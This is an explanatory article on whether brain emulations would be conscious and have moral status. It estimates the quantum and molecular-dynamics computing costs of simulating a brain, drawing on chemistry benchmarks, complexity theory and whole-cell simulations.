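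According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), such a computer would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, rather than count as a single causal entity, whatever software it ran. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a simplified case, a system of on-off units and a computer that simulated it perfectly. They found that the two were functionally equivalent but, by the theory's standards, not equivalent in experience.

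*What we are is more than what we do* accepts that an artificial brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Under the theory, silicon chips wired together like neurons might therefore be conscious while a supercomputer running the same model was not.

Supporters of the theory have to accept that an emulation on a supercomputer could sincerely report terrible pain and feel almost nothing, which is the kind of mismatch that Chalmers finds implausible. Kanai and Ma criticize arguments like that of Findlay and colleagues for treating the computer's hardware elements as the units of analysis. They see this as a choice imposed from outside, since the system's own natural units might be combinations of those elements. They acknowledge that their own view is a substantive position and not a neutral starting point. The calculation by Findlay and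 colleagues shows what the theory implies about computers, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

### Biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He rejects computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism strictly, as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. Seth is less strict, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. An emulation on an ordinary computer copies what neurons do, but it isn't alive, and simulating a metabolism as well wouldn't make it alive.

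Other researchers disagree about what is special about life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general position but thinks he is probably wrong to rely on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its errors. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials to argue that researchers are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious system can be made of.

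Some biological naturalists may also reject the claim about behaviour. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes one version of the view, which he doesn't find entirely compelling. It holds that computers as currently built lack something, perhaps a metabolism, and so can't reach some level of functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. If that were true of emulations, they would fail at things people can do, and testers could detect those failures.

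Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) separate intelligence from consciousness more sharply in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*. They consider silicon-based AI unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) replies that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes performing any function. Every ability an experimenter could measure then counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness, so their definition rules out machine consciousness before anyone does an experiment.

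In a commentary on Seth's article, Fleming and the philosopher Nick Shea had already argued that it is an empirical question whether mental functions depend on biological detail. Fleming thinks it is arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might depend on overlooked biology while planning and imagination do not. He adds that even if researchers find such biology, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon.

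### The moral status of an emulation

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Many people think moral status depends on consciousness, because a conscious being can suffer.

If Chalmers is right, an accurate emulation of a person has the same kinds of experiences as that person, so an experiment that causes the emulation pain hurts someone, and running a second copy creates a second being that can suffer. He describes a man called Dave whose brain stays intact when engineers make an emulation of it, called DigiDave. Chalmers writes that DigiDave "presumably has some rights", but that it is natural to think only the biological Dave has a right to Dave's possessions and friends.

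According to integrated information theory, how much an emulation experiences depends on its hardware. It would have almost no experiences on a conventional computer, and therefore little of the moral status that depends on experience, but it might have a full range of them on chips with a brain-like causal structure. Moving it between the two could change what people owe it without changing anything it said or did. Searle also holds that running the right program is never enough to produce pain, though a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could feel it.

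Biological naturalism implies that an emulation on ordinary hardware can't suffer, while an artificial system that was alive in the relevant sense might. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) includes machines that only seem conscious among the moral risks. Giving them rights could prevent people from turning them off, and treating them as unfeeling might harm the people who do so. Seth, Block and Tononi also worry that concern for machines would distract from the welfare of humans and other animals.

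Fleming questions whether moral status depends on consciousness. He suggests that it might rest on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to keep their internal conditions stable. If so, an emulation could have every function that people associate with consciousness and still have no moral status.

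## What a full quantum simulation would cost

Premises 1 to 3 put no limit on time or memory. The most literal approach would therefore be to simulate a brain's complete quantum state, including every electron and atomic nucleus, so that nothing that might matter is left out. Every known exact method for doing this on an ordinary computer needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the number of particles.

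### Why a quantum state is so large

Describing the quantum state of n parts with two levels each, such as n qubits or the spins of n electrons, requires 2^n amplitudes, one for each combination of levels. Two parts need four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Storing two amplitudes for each part separately, or 2n in all, would take much less memory, but this works only if the parts are independent. If the first part has amplitudes a and b and the second has c and d, the joint amplitudes for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are ac, ad, bc and bd. In a state where 00 and 11 are equally likely and the other two outcomes never occur, ad must be zero, so a or d is zero. But then ac or bd is also zero, which would mean that 00 or 11 never occurs. Separate amplitudes therefore can't describe this state. Physicists call such parts entangled, and parts that interact usually become entangled.

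A program can simulate a hundred coin flips without tracking all 2^100 joint outcomes, because it can flip each coin once and follow the single result. But quantum amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two routes to the same outcome can cancel, and a program that picks one route at random misses the cancellation.

The full quantum state of 50 two-level parts is a list of 2^50 amplitudes. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing it takes about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes). For 300 parts, the list has about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so the list wouldn't fit even if every atom could store an amplitude.

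In practice the limit is about 50 qubits. In *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) simulated a general-purpose 50-qubit quantum computer on JUPITER, a machine in Jülich, Germany. Their 16,384 processor units could hold about 2.3 petabytes of the state, an eighth of what they needed at 16 bytes per amplitude, so they stored each amplitude in 2 bytes, which usually loses some precision. Among the full-state simulators surveyed in *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), only the Jülich program has gone beyond 42 qubits. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed, so a computer with a thousand times JUPITER's memory would reach only about 60.

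### How chemists avoid the exponential

Chemists routinely study molecules with far more than 50 two-level parts. These parts are spin orbitals, each of which can hold one electron of a given spin or be empty. The low-energy states of most molecules are much simpler than an arbitrary list of 2^n amplitudes, and several methods take advantage of this.

Density functional theory works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of the full state. It needs a formula, called a functional, that gives the energy for any density. Nobody has a practical exact functional, so chemists approximate it. Coupled cluster theory starts from one arrangement of electrons in orbitals and adds corrections in which one, two or more electrons jump to other orbitals. With jumps of up to four electrons, the work grows as roughly the tenth power of the molecule's size, which is still not exponential.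 The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) stores the state as a chain of small tables. Larger tables can represent more entanglement.

Each method fails when its assumption is false. Different approximate functionals can give different answers about which of several states has the lowest energy. Coupled cluster theory gives wrong results if it starts from an arrangement too unlike the true state, and DMRG needs enormous tables if distant parts of the chain are strongly entangled.

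A standard test is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms in nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The usual model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, or 152 spin orbitals, so a complete list of amplitudes would have about 6 × 10^45 entries. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary computers to estimate the model's lowest energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which many researchers had thought was beyond such machines. Chemists call this level of accuracy chemical accuracy. An error of that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted rate of a reaction at body temperature by a factor of about five.

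Zhai and colleagues' main insight was that FeMoco has many competing states, most of them fairly simple. There are 35 ways to arrange the directions of its metal atoms' spins, and 78,750 arrangements once the positions of certain electrons are included. The team ranked hundreds of starting arrangements with quick calculations, applied more accurate methods to the best ones and extrapolated to the exact energy. According to *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026), the calculation would ideally take less than a minute on the supercomputer Frontier, but it has no formal error bound.

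These methods can also give a wrong answer that looks right. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, checked published DMRG energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. One published energy was too high by at least 20 times the margin for chemical accuracy. The team found that DMRG could settle on a higher-energy state and still pass the usual tests of whether a calculation had finished. Approximate methods make much of chemistry tractable, but they don't guarantee a correct answer for every molecule.

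### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer can hold an entangled state directly in its qubits, so n two-level parts need roughly n error-free qubits instead of the 2^n amplitudes an ordinary computer must store. With Lloyd's method, the time to follow the state grows only as a fixed power of the system's size. In a molecule, each term for the force between electrons involves up to four orbitals. Doubling the number of orbitals therefore multiplies the number of terms by about 16, but squares the number of amplitudes an ordinary computer must store.

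A measurement gives the user only one random outcome, not the full list of amplitudes, but a brain simulation needs no more than that.

Simulating physics and chemistry is one of the main known uses of quantum computers, as Aaronson noted in December 2025. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computation needed. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that estimates for a smaller, 54-orbital model of FeMoco fell from about 10^15 of the most resource-intensive basic operations to 3.4 × 10^8. The number of error-free qubits required rose from 111 to 1,137.

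Physical qubits are error-prone, so an error-free "logical" qubit has to be built from many of them. For the 76-orbital model, Low and colleagues estimate 4.5 million physical qubits and 8.6 hours. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reproduces both figures to within 3%. Kroell and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, estimate 7,462 qubits and 3.3 days. Their design uses "cat qubits", which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. They assume that this kind of error is negligible, which would require a rate of around 10^-16. At a rate of 10^-11, their estimate for the 54-orbital model rises from 6,808 qubits to about 12,000.

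Koh and colleagues estimate that a trapped-ion quantum computer would need 15.7 million qubits and 1.4 days for FeMoco, and 14.8 million qubits and 0.9 days for a model of cytochrome P450. Even if the quantum computer cost an optimistic $7,000 an hour, they estimate that ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of the seven systems they studied, and the comparison is uncertain for FeMoco. No such machine exists yet. In August 2026 Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, described large-scale error-corrected quantum computing as "still in the future".

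The orbitals in the FeMoco model belong to 22 atoms, so 4.5 million physical qubits works out to about 200,000 per atom. At that rate, a brain, which has roughly 10^26 atoms, would need about 2 × 10^31 physical qubits. The cat-qubit design would still need more than 300 per atom.

Time is also a problem. Measuring FeMoco's energy to the precision in these estimates is roughly equivalent to simulating the molecule for a few hundredths of a trillionth of a second. If each stretch of that length took 8.6 hours to simulate, one second of brain activity would take tens of billions of years, even with every region of the brain simulated in parallel. This estimate is crude, and better algorithms could shorten the time considerably. But even if the computing resources required grow only polynomially with the size of the system, they can still be far out of reach for 10^26 atoms.

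### Lowest-energy states

All these estimates are for finding a molecule's lowest energy, not for simulating how it changes over time. The usual quantum method, phase estimation, starts from a guess at the lowest-energy state. The probability that it returns the right energy is the squared overlap between the guess and the true state, so a poor guess can make success very unlikely. Koh and colleagues built guesses from two DMRG solutions for the same P450 model, and the squared overlaps differed by more than ten orders of magnitude.

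In the worst case, there is probably no fast way to find a good guess at the lowest-energy state. Alexei Kitaev proved in the late 1990s that finding a system's lowest energy is among the hardest problems in a class called QMA. A quantum computer can quickly check an answer to one of these problems if it is given a suitable quantum state as proof, but it probably can't find the answer quickly by itself. Interacting systems can be designed so that their lowest-energy state encodes the solution to a very hard puzzle.

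A brain simulation doesn't have to find lowest-energy states, because brains don't find them either. Living tissue is warm, constantly uses energy, and is far from its lowest-energy state. If a protein gets stuck in a higher-energy shape in a real brain, an accurate simulation should leave it there. The simulation needs a realistic starting state, which someone has to specify, and a way to follow how that state changes, which Lloyd's method provides.

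### Is the exponential cost unavoidable?

The extended Church-Turing thesis is the claim that an ordinary computer with random digits can simulate any physical process efficiently, with at most a polynomial increase in time. This is a stronger claim than the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. If it were true, ordinary computers could simulate quantum systems without an exponential increase in time. Most researchers think that quantum mechanics makes it false, but nobody has proved this.

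An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of a quantum outcome by adding up the contributions of all the routes to it, one at a time. This takes exponential time but only a polynomial amount of memory. A proof that no fast method exists would therefore also show that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in polynomial time. Such a proof would be difficult because whether these problems exist is a famous open question, known as P versus PSPACE. Quanta Magazine describes statements about all possible algorithms as notoriously hard to prove.

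Beliefs about exponential costs have been wrong before. In October 2026 Aaronson reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that 3SAT, a standard problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes exponential time to solve. The new algorithm's running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), which is slightly slower than exponential. 3SAT is still very hard, and P ≠ NP is still unproved.

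The best theoretical evidence against the extended thesis comes from sampling. In *GapP, Oracles, and Quantum Supremacy*, Aaronson explains that quantum computers can efficiently produce random outcomes whose exact distribution no efficient classical program can match, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect. The hierarchy is an infinite series of problem classes that starts with P and NP, and a collapse would make all the levels above some point the same.

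In August 2026 Aaronson described an experiment in which researchers from the company Qedma and IBM used 74 qubits to simulate a quantum system driven by regular pulses. He wrote that, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory, the reality of quantum advantage was "no longer a live question". A commenter named Dan objected that specialists in classical simulation had paid little attention to that problem, and that a toaster also simulates the browning of bread better than any supercomputer. Such experiments show that quantum computers outperform the best known classical methods on the problems tested, but they can't rule out better classical methods that nobody has discovered.

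### Photons, permanents and VP ≠ VNP

Boson sampling, which Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed, provides the clearest example of a simple physical system that seems hard to simulate. Identical photons enter a network of mirrors and beam splitters, and detectors record where they come out. The amplitude for each pattern of detections is the permanent of a matrix A that describes the network:

per(A) = Σ_σ a_{1,σ(1)} a_{2,σ(2)} … a_{n,σ(n)}

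The sum runs over every way σ of matching the n incoming photons with the n places where photons come out. For two photons, the sum is a₁₁a₂₂ + a₁₂a₂₁. In a balanced beam splitter these two terms cancel, so identical photons that enter from different sides always leave from the same side.

Electrons that don't interact with one another follow almost the same formula, except that half the terms have a minus sign. The result is the determinant, which a computer can calculate quickly, whereas the best known methods for calculating the permanent take about 2^n steps. Aaronson's *Quantum supremacy, now with BosonSampling* discusses an experiment in which physicists in Hefei, China, detected 40 to 70 photons at a time, up to and beyond the point where a supercomputer could feasibly check the results.

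On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. VP contains families of polynomials computable with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, such as the determinant. VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent, which the proofs show is not in VP. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent this way takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c, and OpenAI's gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both bounds are more than polynomial but less than exponential.

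This settles a question about exact calculation by addition and multiplication. The number of these operations needed could still be anywhere between these bounds and about 2^n. Ordinary computers can also compare numbers, round them and manipulate their individual digits, and the proofs don't rule out a fast method that uses these operations. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result implies neither the corresponding statement about ordinary computers nor P ≠ NP.

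The result also doesn't prove that boson sampling is hard. Simulating the photons only requires producing outcomes with roughly the right probabilities, and a program might do that without calculating any permanent exactly. The case for hardness depends on two conjectures, as *Weak Permanent Anti-Concentration for Random Gaussian Matrices in Boson Sampling* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. The first, which VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle, is that approximating the permanents of typical random matrices is hard. The second is that these permanents are rarely very close to zero. Meng and colleagues proved a weak form of the second, and Aaronson reported in August 2026 that Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung had announced a proof of the full conjecture.

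### Does the brain need its quantum state?

The computation grows exponentially because routes can cancel, but in warm tissue most of this cancellation disappears almost immediately. If an ion is in a superposition of two places, nearby molecules respond differently to each place. Their states soon depend on where the ion is, and the two possibilities can then no longer interfere in any way that affects what happens next. After this process, called decoherence, a program can pick one possibility at random and follow it, as it can with coin tosses.

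In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly this happens in neurons. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have around a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once. He found that collisions and electric forces would destroy this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. For superpositions in microtubules, the protein tubes at the centre of Penrose and Hameroff's theory, he calculated about 10^-13 seconds. Neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the longer time is at least ten billion times too short.

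Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs, in which the superposed states are much closer together and the surroundings take longer to destroy the superposition. They calculated that superpositions would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, and argued that electrically charged layers and ordered water around the microtubules could extend this a thousandfold, into the range of neural activity. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists usually observe. *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in Hagan and colleagues' own treatment of temperature. Their revised times also depend on special protection inside cells, so they mainly show what conditions the theory requires, rather than how neurons behave.

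The physicist Henry Stapp also replied to Tegmark, in an article with the same title as Tegmark's. Stapp (2000) proposed that a person's thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects that decoherence leaves intact. Tegmark's calculation doesn't refute this theory, because the theory doesn't need long-lived superpositions. But Stapp supports it mainly by what it would explain, not by measurements of such an influence in neurons.

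A blog post from IQIM, Caltech's quantum information institute, speculated that the brain might contain a boson sampling module. Boson sampling needs identical particles that pass through a network almost undisturbed, and the post doesn't identify any part of the brain that provides these conditions.

Even with decoherence, quantum mechanics determines how strong bonds are, how molecules absorb light and how easily a proton can tunnel through a barrier. These effects usually involve small groups of atoms, so chemists can calculate them separately and pass the results to a simpler model as forces or reaction rates.

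A more promising proposal for long-lasting quantum effects involves the spins of atomic nuclei, which interact only weakly with their surroundings. In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested that the brain might use the nuclei of phosphorus atoms in this way:

1. An enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphate groups, leaving their phosphorus nuclei entangled.
2. The phosphates join with calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters with the formula Ca₉(PO₄)₆, which protect the spins.
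3. Entangled clusters enter different neurons, and their spins affect whether they bind together and break up.
4. Clusters that break up release calcium, which makes a neuron release neurotransmitters. The entanglement could therefore coordinate the firing of separate cells.

Fisher estimated that the entanglement could last for many hours. Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated in 2018 that 37 minutes was the upper limit under ideal conditions, and that the real figure was probably much lower. Even a few seconds is much longer than a spike lasts, so decoherence alone doesn't rule out the proposal. The main uncertainty is whether the other steps happen in living neurons.

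Recent experiments have tested parts of these theories. In 2025 Joshua Straub, Fisher and colleagues mixed calcium phosphate solutions with one of two lithium isotopes, which have different nuclear spins. Lithium-7 produced more visible particles than lithium-6 under some conditions, as Fisher's theory would allow. But the isotopes also differ in mass. The experiment also took place in solution and didn't measure entanglement.

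In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that microtubules re-emit a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorb than their separate protein units do, and interpreted this as a collective quantum effect called superradiance. The light comes out within billionths of a second, so the effect doesn't show that superpositions last as long as neural signals. The same year, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that the anaesthetic may act on microtubules, but the drug could have worked by changing an ordinary function of microtubules, such as transporting materials inside neurons.

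If Fisher turned out to be right, a brain simulation would have to track some nuclear spins as quantum objects, but not the joint state of every electron. The computation required would depend on how many spins were entangled together. Separate entangled pairs would need only four amplitudes each. A single entangled group of eight Posner molecules would contain 48 phosphorus nuclei, nearly the limit of what JUPITER can simulate exactly.

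## What simulating every atom would cost

Quantum superpositions disappear so quickly in warm tissue that a program could treat each atom as a small ball with a definite position. The computation would then grow in proportion to the number of atoms, rather than exponentially as it does for the full quantum state. Experts disagree about whether an emulation needs this much detail. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments and models can show whether it has to include individual molecules and their changing shapes.

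### How molecular dynamics works

Molecular dynamics is a simulation method that moves every atom in tiny time steps according to the forces on it. The program starts with a position x and a velocity v for each atom, then repeats a loop:

1. Calculate the force F on each atom from the current positions of the atoms around it.
2. Divide the force by the atom's mass m to get its acceleration.
3. Change the velocity by (F/m)Δt and the position by vΔt, where Δt is the time step.
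4. Return to step 1 with the new positions.

The rule for calculating the forces is called a force field. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual form. The force field treats a chemical bond as a spring with energy k(r − r₀)², where r is the bond's length, r₀ its resting length and k its stiffness. Similar terms control the angle between two bonds and the twisting of groups of four atoms. Atoms that share no bond repel each other at very short range, attract each other weakly a little further apart, and exert electric forces at any distance. Chemists choose constants such as k and r₀ to match quantum calculations and experiments.

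A brain's 10^26 atoms form about 5 × 10^51 pairs, far too many to calculate one by one. In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues describe the standard solution. The program calculates forces directly only between atoms within about a nanometre of each other. It handles longer-range electrical forces by spreading all the charge over a regular grid and calculating the combined effect with a fast Fourier transform. The work per atom then stays nearly constant as the system grows.

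The time step has to be much shorter than the fastest motion in the system. A hydrogen atom bonded to carbon vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so programs usually take steps of one or two femtoseconds. If the steps are much longer, the atoms overshoot and the simulated molecules soon fly apart.

Standard molecular dynamics treats chemical bonds as springs that can stretch but never break, so it leaves out chemical reactions. It can show sodium ions rushing through an open channel during a spike, but not a pump splitting ATP, the cell's fuel, to push the ions back out, or an enzyme attaching a phosphate group to a protein. Neurons use reactions like the attachment of phosphate groups to strengthen and weaken synapses. In their Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would be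 severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. Simulating every atom with an ordinary force field would therefore leave out synaptic changes that a much coarser model could include.

### The estimate for a brain

The cost is the product of three numbers:

- **Atoms.** A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres. That much water contains 4.7 × 10^25 molecules of three atoms each, or about 10^26 atoms.
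- **Steps.** At one femtosecond per step, a simulated second takes 10^15 steps.
- **Operations per atom and step.** LAMMPS's *Benchmarks*, from the manual of a widely used molecular dynamics program, gives measured values of 11,000 for water and 16,000 for a standard biomolecular force field called CHARMM.

Multiplying 10^26 by 10^15 by 10^4 gives 10^45 FLOP/s for a simulation that runs at the speed of a real brain. Two-femtosecond steps would halve this to about 5 × 10^44 FLOP/s.

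An exascale computer, which performs 10^18 operations a second, would need 10^27 seconds, or about 3 × 10^19 years, to simulate one second of brain activity. That is more than two billion times the age of the universe. The fastest machine on the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the list's test problem and would take a little under half as long. These times are underestimates, because LAMMPS typically uses only a few percent of a processor's peak speed, while the machines on the list reach 50 to 90 percent on the test problem.

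A computer a thousand times faster than an exascale machine would still take 3 × 10^16 years to simulate one second. Reaching real time from exascale would require increasing speed a thousandfold nine times in a row. Even taking a year to simulate each second would require a machine about 3 × 10^19 times faster than exascale.

Even one neuron is too much to simulate atom by atom. *The Ferocious Complexity Of The Cell*, a blog post that makes a similar estimate, assumes a neuron has a volume of 6,000 cubic micrometres. This seems reasonable, since dividing the brain's volume by its 86 billion neurons gives about 16,000 cubic micrometres each, including a share of the glia, blood vessels and fluid. That volume of water, 6,000 cubic micrometres, contains about 6 × 10^14 atoms. (The post's figure of 175 trillion is too low because it counts molecules instead of atoms.) An exascale computer would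 take about 300,000 years to simulate this neuron for a thousandth of a second, the length of one spike.

Today's supercomputers also have far too little memory. Each atom needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, which take up 48 bytes at standard precision. A whole brain would need about 5 × 10^27 bytes, about two trillion times the 2.3 petabytes that JUPITER used for its 50-qubit simulation.

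### The longest and largest simulations

Engineers can simulate a larger system by dividing its atoms among more processors, but they can't divide up time the same way because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Simulating a longer period therefore requires faster steps, which are much harder to achieve.

D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, builds supercomputers called Anton that do only molecular dynamics. The first one simulated a small protein in water for just over a millisecond, about a hundred times longer than the previous record. The current version is much faster. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that a 512-chip machine simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds a day. At that rate, simulating one second would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

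Simulating a brain would require 10^20 of these machines, even if they could exchange data without delay. AIwire (2024) puts each machine's power use at 400 kilowatts, so together they would consume about a tenth of the Sun's output, and they would still take 27 years to simulate one second.

The same article describes a run on a single very large chip made by Cerebras. The chip completed 1.1 million steps a second, 20% faster than Anton 3 and 748 times faster than the supercomputer Frontier. With one-femtosecond steps, a simulated second would still take 29 years. Light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, so processors that exchange results after every step could never simulate a brain in real time, but the argument for machine intelligence doesn't require that speed.

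Most researchers run much shorter simulations, usually nanoseconds to microseconds long, according to *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025). The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center has a 64-chip Anton 3 that outside scientists can use to simulate several million atoms at microseconds per day, according to the center's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation*. Longer runs are also a harder test of the force field. When the first Anton reached a millisecond, Shaw and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully established how well the usual force fields work over such long runs.

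The largest atom-by-atom models of biological material have around a billion atoms. In *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues (2026) built such a model of a coronavirus inside a droplet of lung fluid 270 nanometres across. They could adjust the starting positions to remove excessive forces, but they couldn't run the simulation because calculating the long-range electric forces needed too much memory. A brain has about 10^17 times as many atoms as this droplet.

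Simulations of metals are far larger. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes a simulation of the steel in nuclear reactor vessels, with 708,600 blocks of 2 trillion atoms each, or 1.4 × 10^18 atoms in total. That is about a hundred-millionth of the number in a brain. The project also aims to simulate years of ageing. A year contains 3 × 10^22 femtoseconds, so the program can't be moving every atom one femtosecond at a time. Steel allows shortcuts because its atoms mostly stay in place in a crystal, whereas brain tissue is mostly water, whose molecules constantly move past one another.

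### Learned force fields

A learned force field replaces the springs with a function, often a neural network, that computes the force on an atom from the arrangement of its neighbours. Researchers train the function on quantum calculations for small groups of atoms. It can come close to quantum accuracy without repeating the quantum calculation at every step. If the training examples include bonds breaking and forming, it can also handle reactions.

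The improvement is in accuracy, and it requires more computation per step than an ordinary force field. The table uses LAMMPS benchmarks for three force fields, including SNAP, which is learned, and ReaxFF, an older kind that recalculates the bonds as the atoms move. The benchmarks use different materials, so the comparison is rough.

| Force field | Operations per atom and step | FLOP/s for a brain in real time | Years per simulated second at 10^18 FLOP/s |
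|---|---|---|---|
| CHARMM (bonds are springs) | 16,000 | 1.6 × 10^45 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ReaxFF (bonds can break) | 160,000 | 1.6 × 10^46 | 5 × 10^20 |
| SNAP (learned) | 1,100,000 | 1.1 × 10^47 | 3.5 × 10^21 |

Neural networks offset some of this computation by using hardware more efficiently. In the steel simulation, the network ran at 80 petaflop/s (8 × 10^16 FLOP/s), or 40% of the computer's peak. LAMMPS reached 1 to 8% of peak in most of its tests and up to 12% with SNAP. Even perfect efficiency would barely narrow a gap of more than 25 orders of magnitude.

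### Grouping atoms into beads

Combining several atoms into a single particle reduces the work. The Martini force field, for example, represents up to four heavier atoms and their attached hydrogens as one bead. The program then has fewer particles to move, and the forces between them vary more smoothly, so it can take longer time steps. Together these changes make a simulation about a thousand times faster, according to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023).

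They used Martini to build a model of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium 400 nanometres across that scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute had stripped down to 493 genes. The model included about 60,000 proteins in the cell's interior, 503 ribosomes (the machines that make proteins), the whole chromosome and 1.3 million fat molecules in the membrane. To save work, the team took most of the proteins' shapes from the prediction program AlphaFold2 and did not simulate how they fold. With the surrounding water, the model had 561 million beads, representing more than six billion atoms. The simulation software had difficulty with so many particles, and the team had not yet managed to run the model.

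Three years later, Westendorp and colleagues simulated a version with half the diameter, and so an eighth of the volume, for one nanosecond. They also simulated the interior of a mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy, for a nanosecond, using the shape of a real one from a mouse neuron. This model had 985 million beads, equivalent to more than 10 billion atoms, but contained only the ten most abundant soluble proteins in each of the mitochondrion's two compartments.

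Grouping atoms into beads also loses information. Stevens and colleagues note that Martini can't simulate changes in the local folding of a protein chain. Even with a thousandfold reduction in computation, simulating a whole brain would take 10^42 FLOP/s.

### A whole cell, molecule by molecule

A model can save more computation by treating each protein or other large molecule as a single particle that moves at random and sometimes reacts. Such a model has no water molecules, because the random movement already represents their collisions with everything else.

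In one common version, the program divides space into cubes with sides of length ℓ. During a time step Δt, a molecule jumps into each neighbouring cube with probability DΔt/ℓ², where D measures how quickly it diffuses. Molecules in the same cube can react, with a probability that depends on the reaction's measured rate. A protein with a D of one square micrometre per second stays in a 10-nanometre cube for about 17 microseconds, so the steps can be billions of times longer than in molecular dynamics. The program can include bonds breaking and forming, because each reaction is a rule that turns some particles into others. But somebody has to know the reaction and its rate beforehand, whereas an accurate enough force field would produce both from the motion of the atoms.

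The most complete model of this kind simulates the life of JCVI-syn3A from birth to division. Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published it in March 2026, as Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. It includes:

- copying the chromosome and separating the copies;
- reading the genes and making proteins from them;
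- the chemical reactions of metabolism, which supply the building blocks for DNA and so affect how fast the chromosome is copied;
- the growth of the membrane and the division of the cell.

No single method handles all of this, so the group combined several. It modeled the chromosome, for example, as a chain that random forces push around. Copying the chromosome slowed the simulation so much that the group ran the chromosome on one graphics processor (GPU) and everything else on another. On the two GPUs, simulating a full 105-minute cell cycle took four to six days. The group simulated 50 cells, which took 15,000 GPU hours, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026).

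No two simulated cells were the same, because molecules move and react at random. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that on average they divided within two minutes of the time real cells take. Thornburg and colleagues' simulations also matched measurements of how long the cell's RNA messages last, how many ribosomes it has and how its proteins are distributed. A cell that is copying its chromosome has more copies of the region where copying starts than of the region where it ends, and the model reproduced the ratio measured by DNA sequencing.

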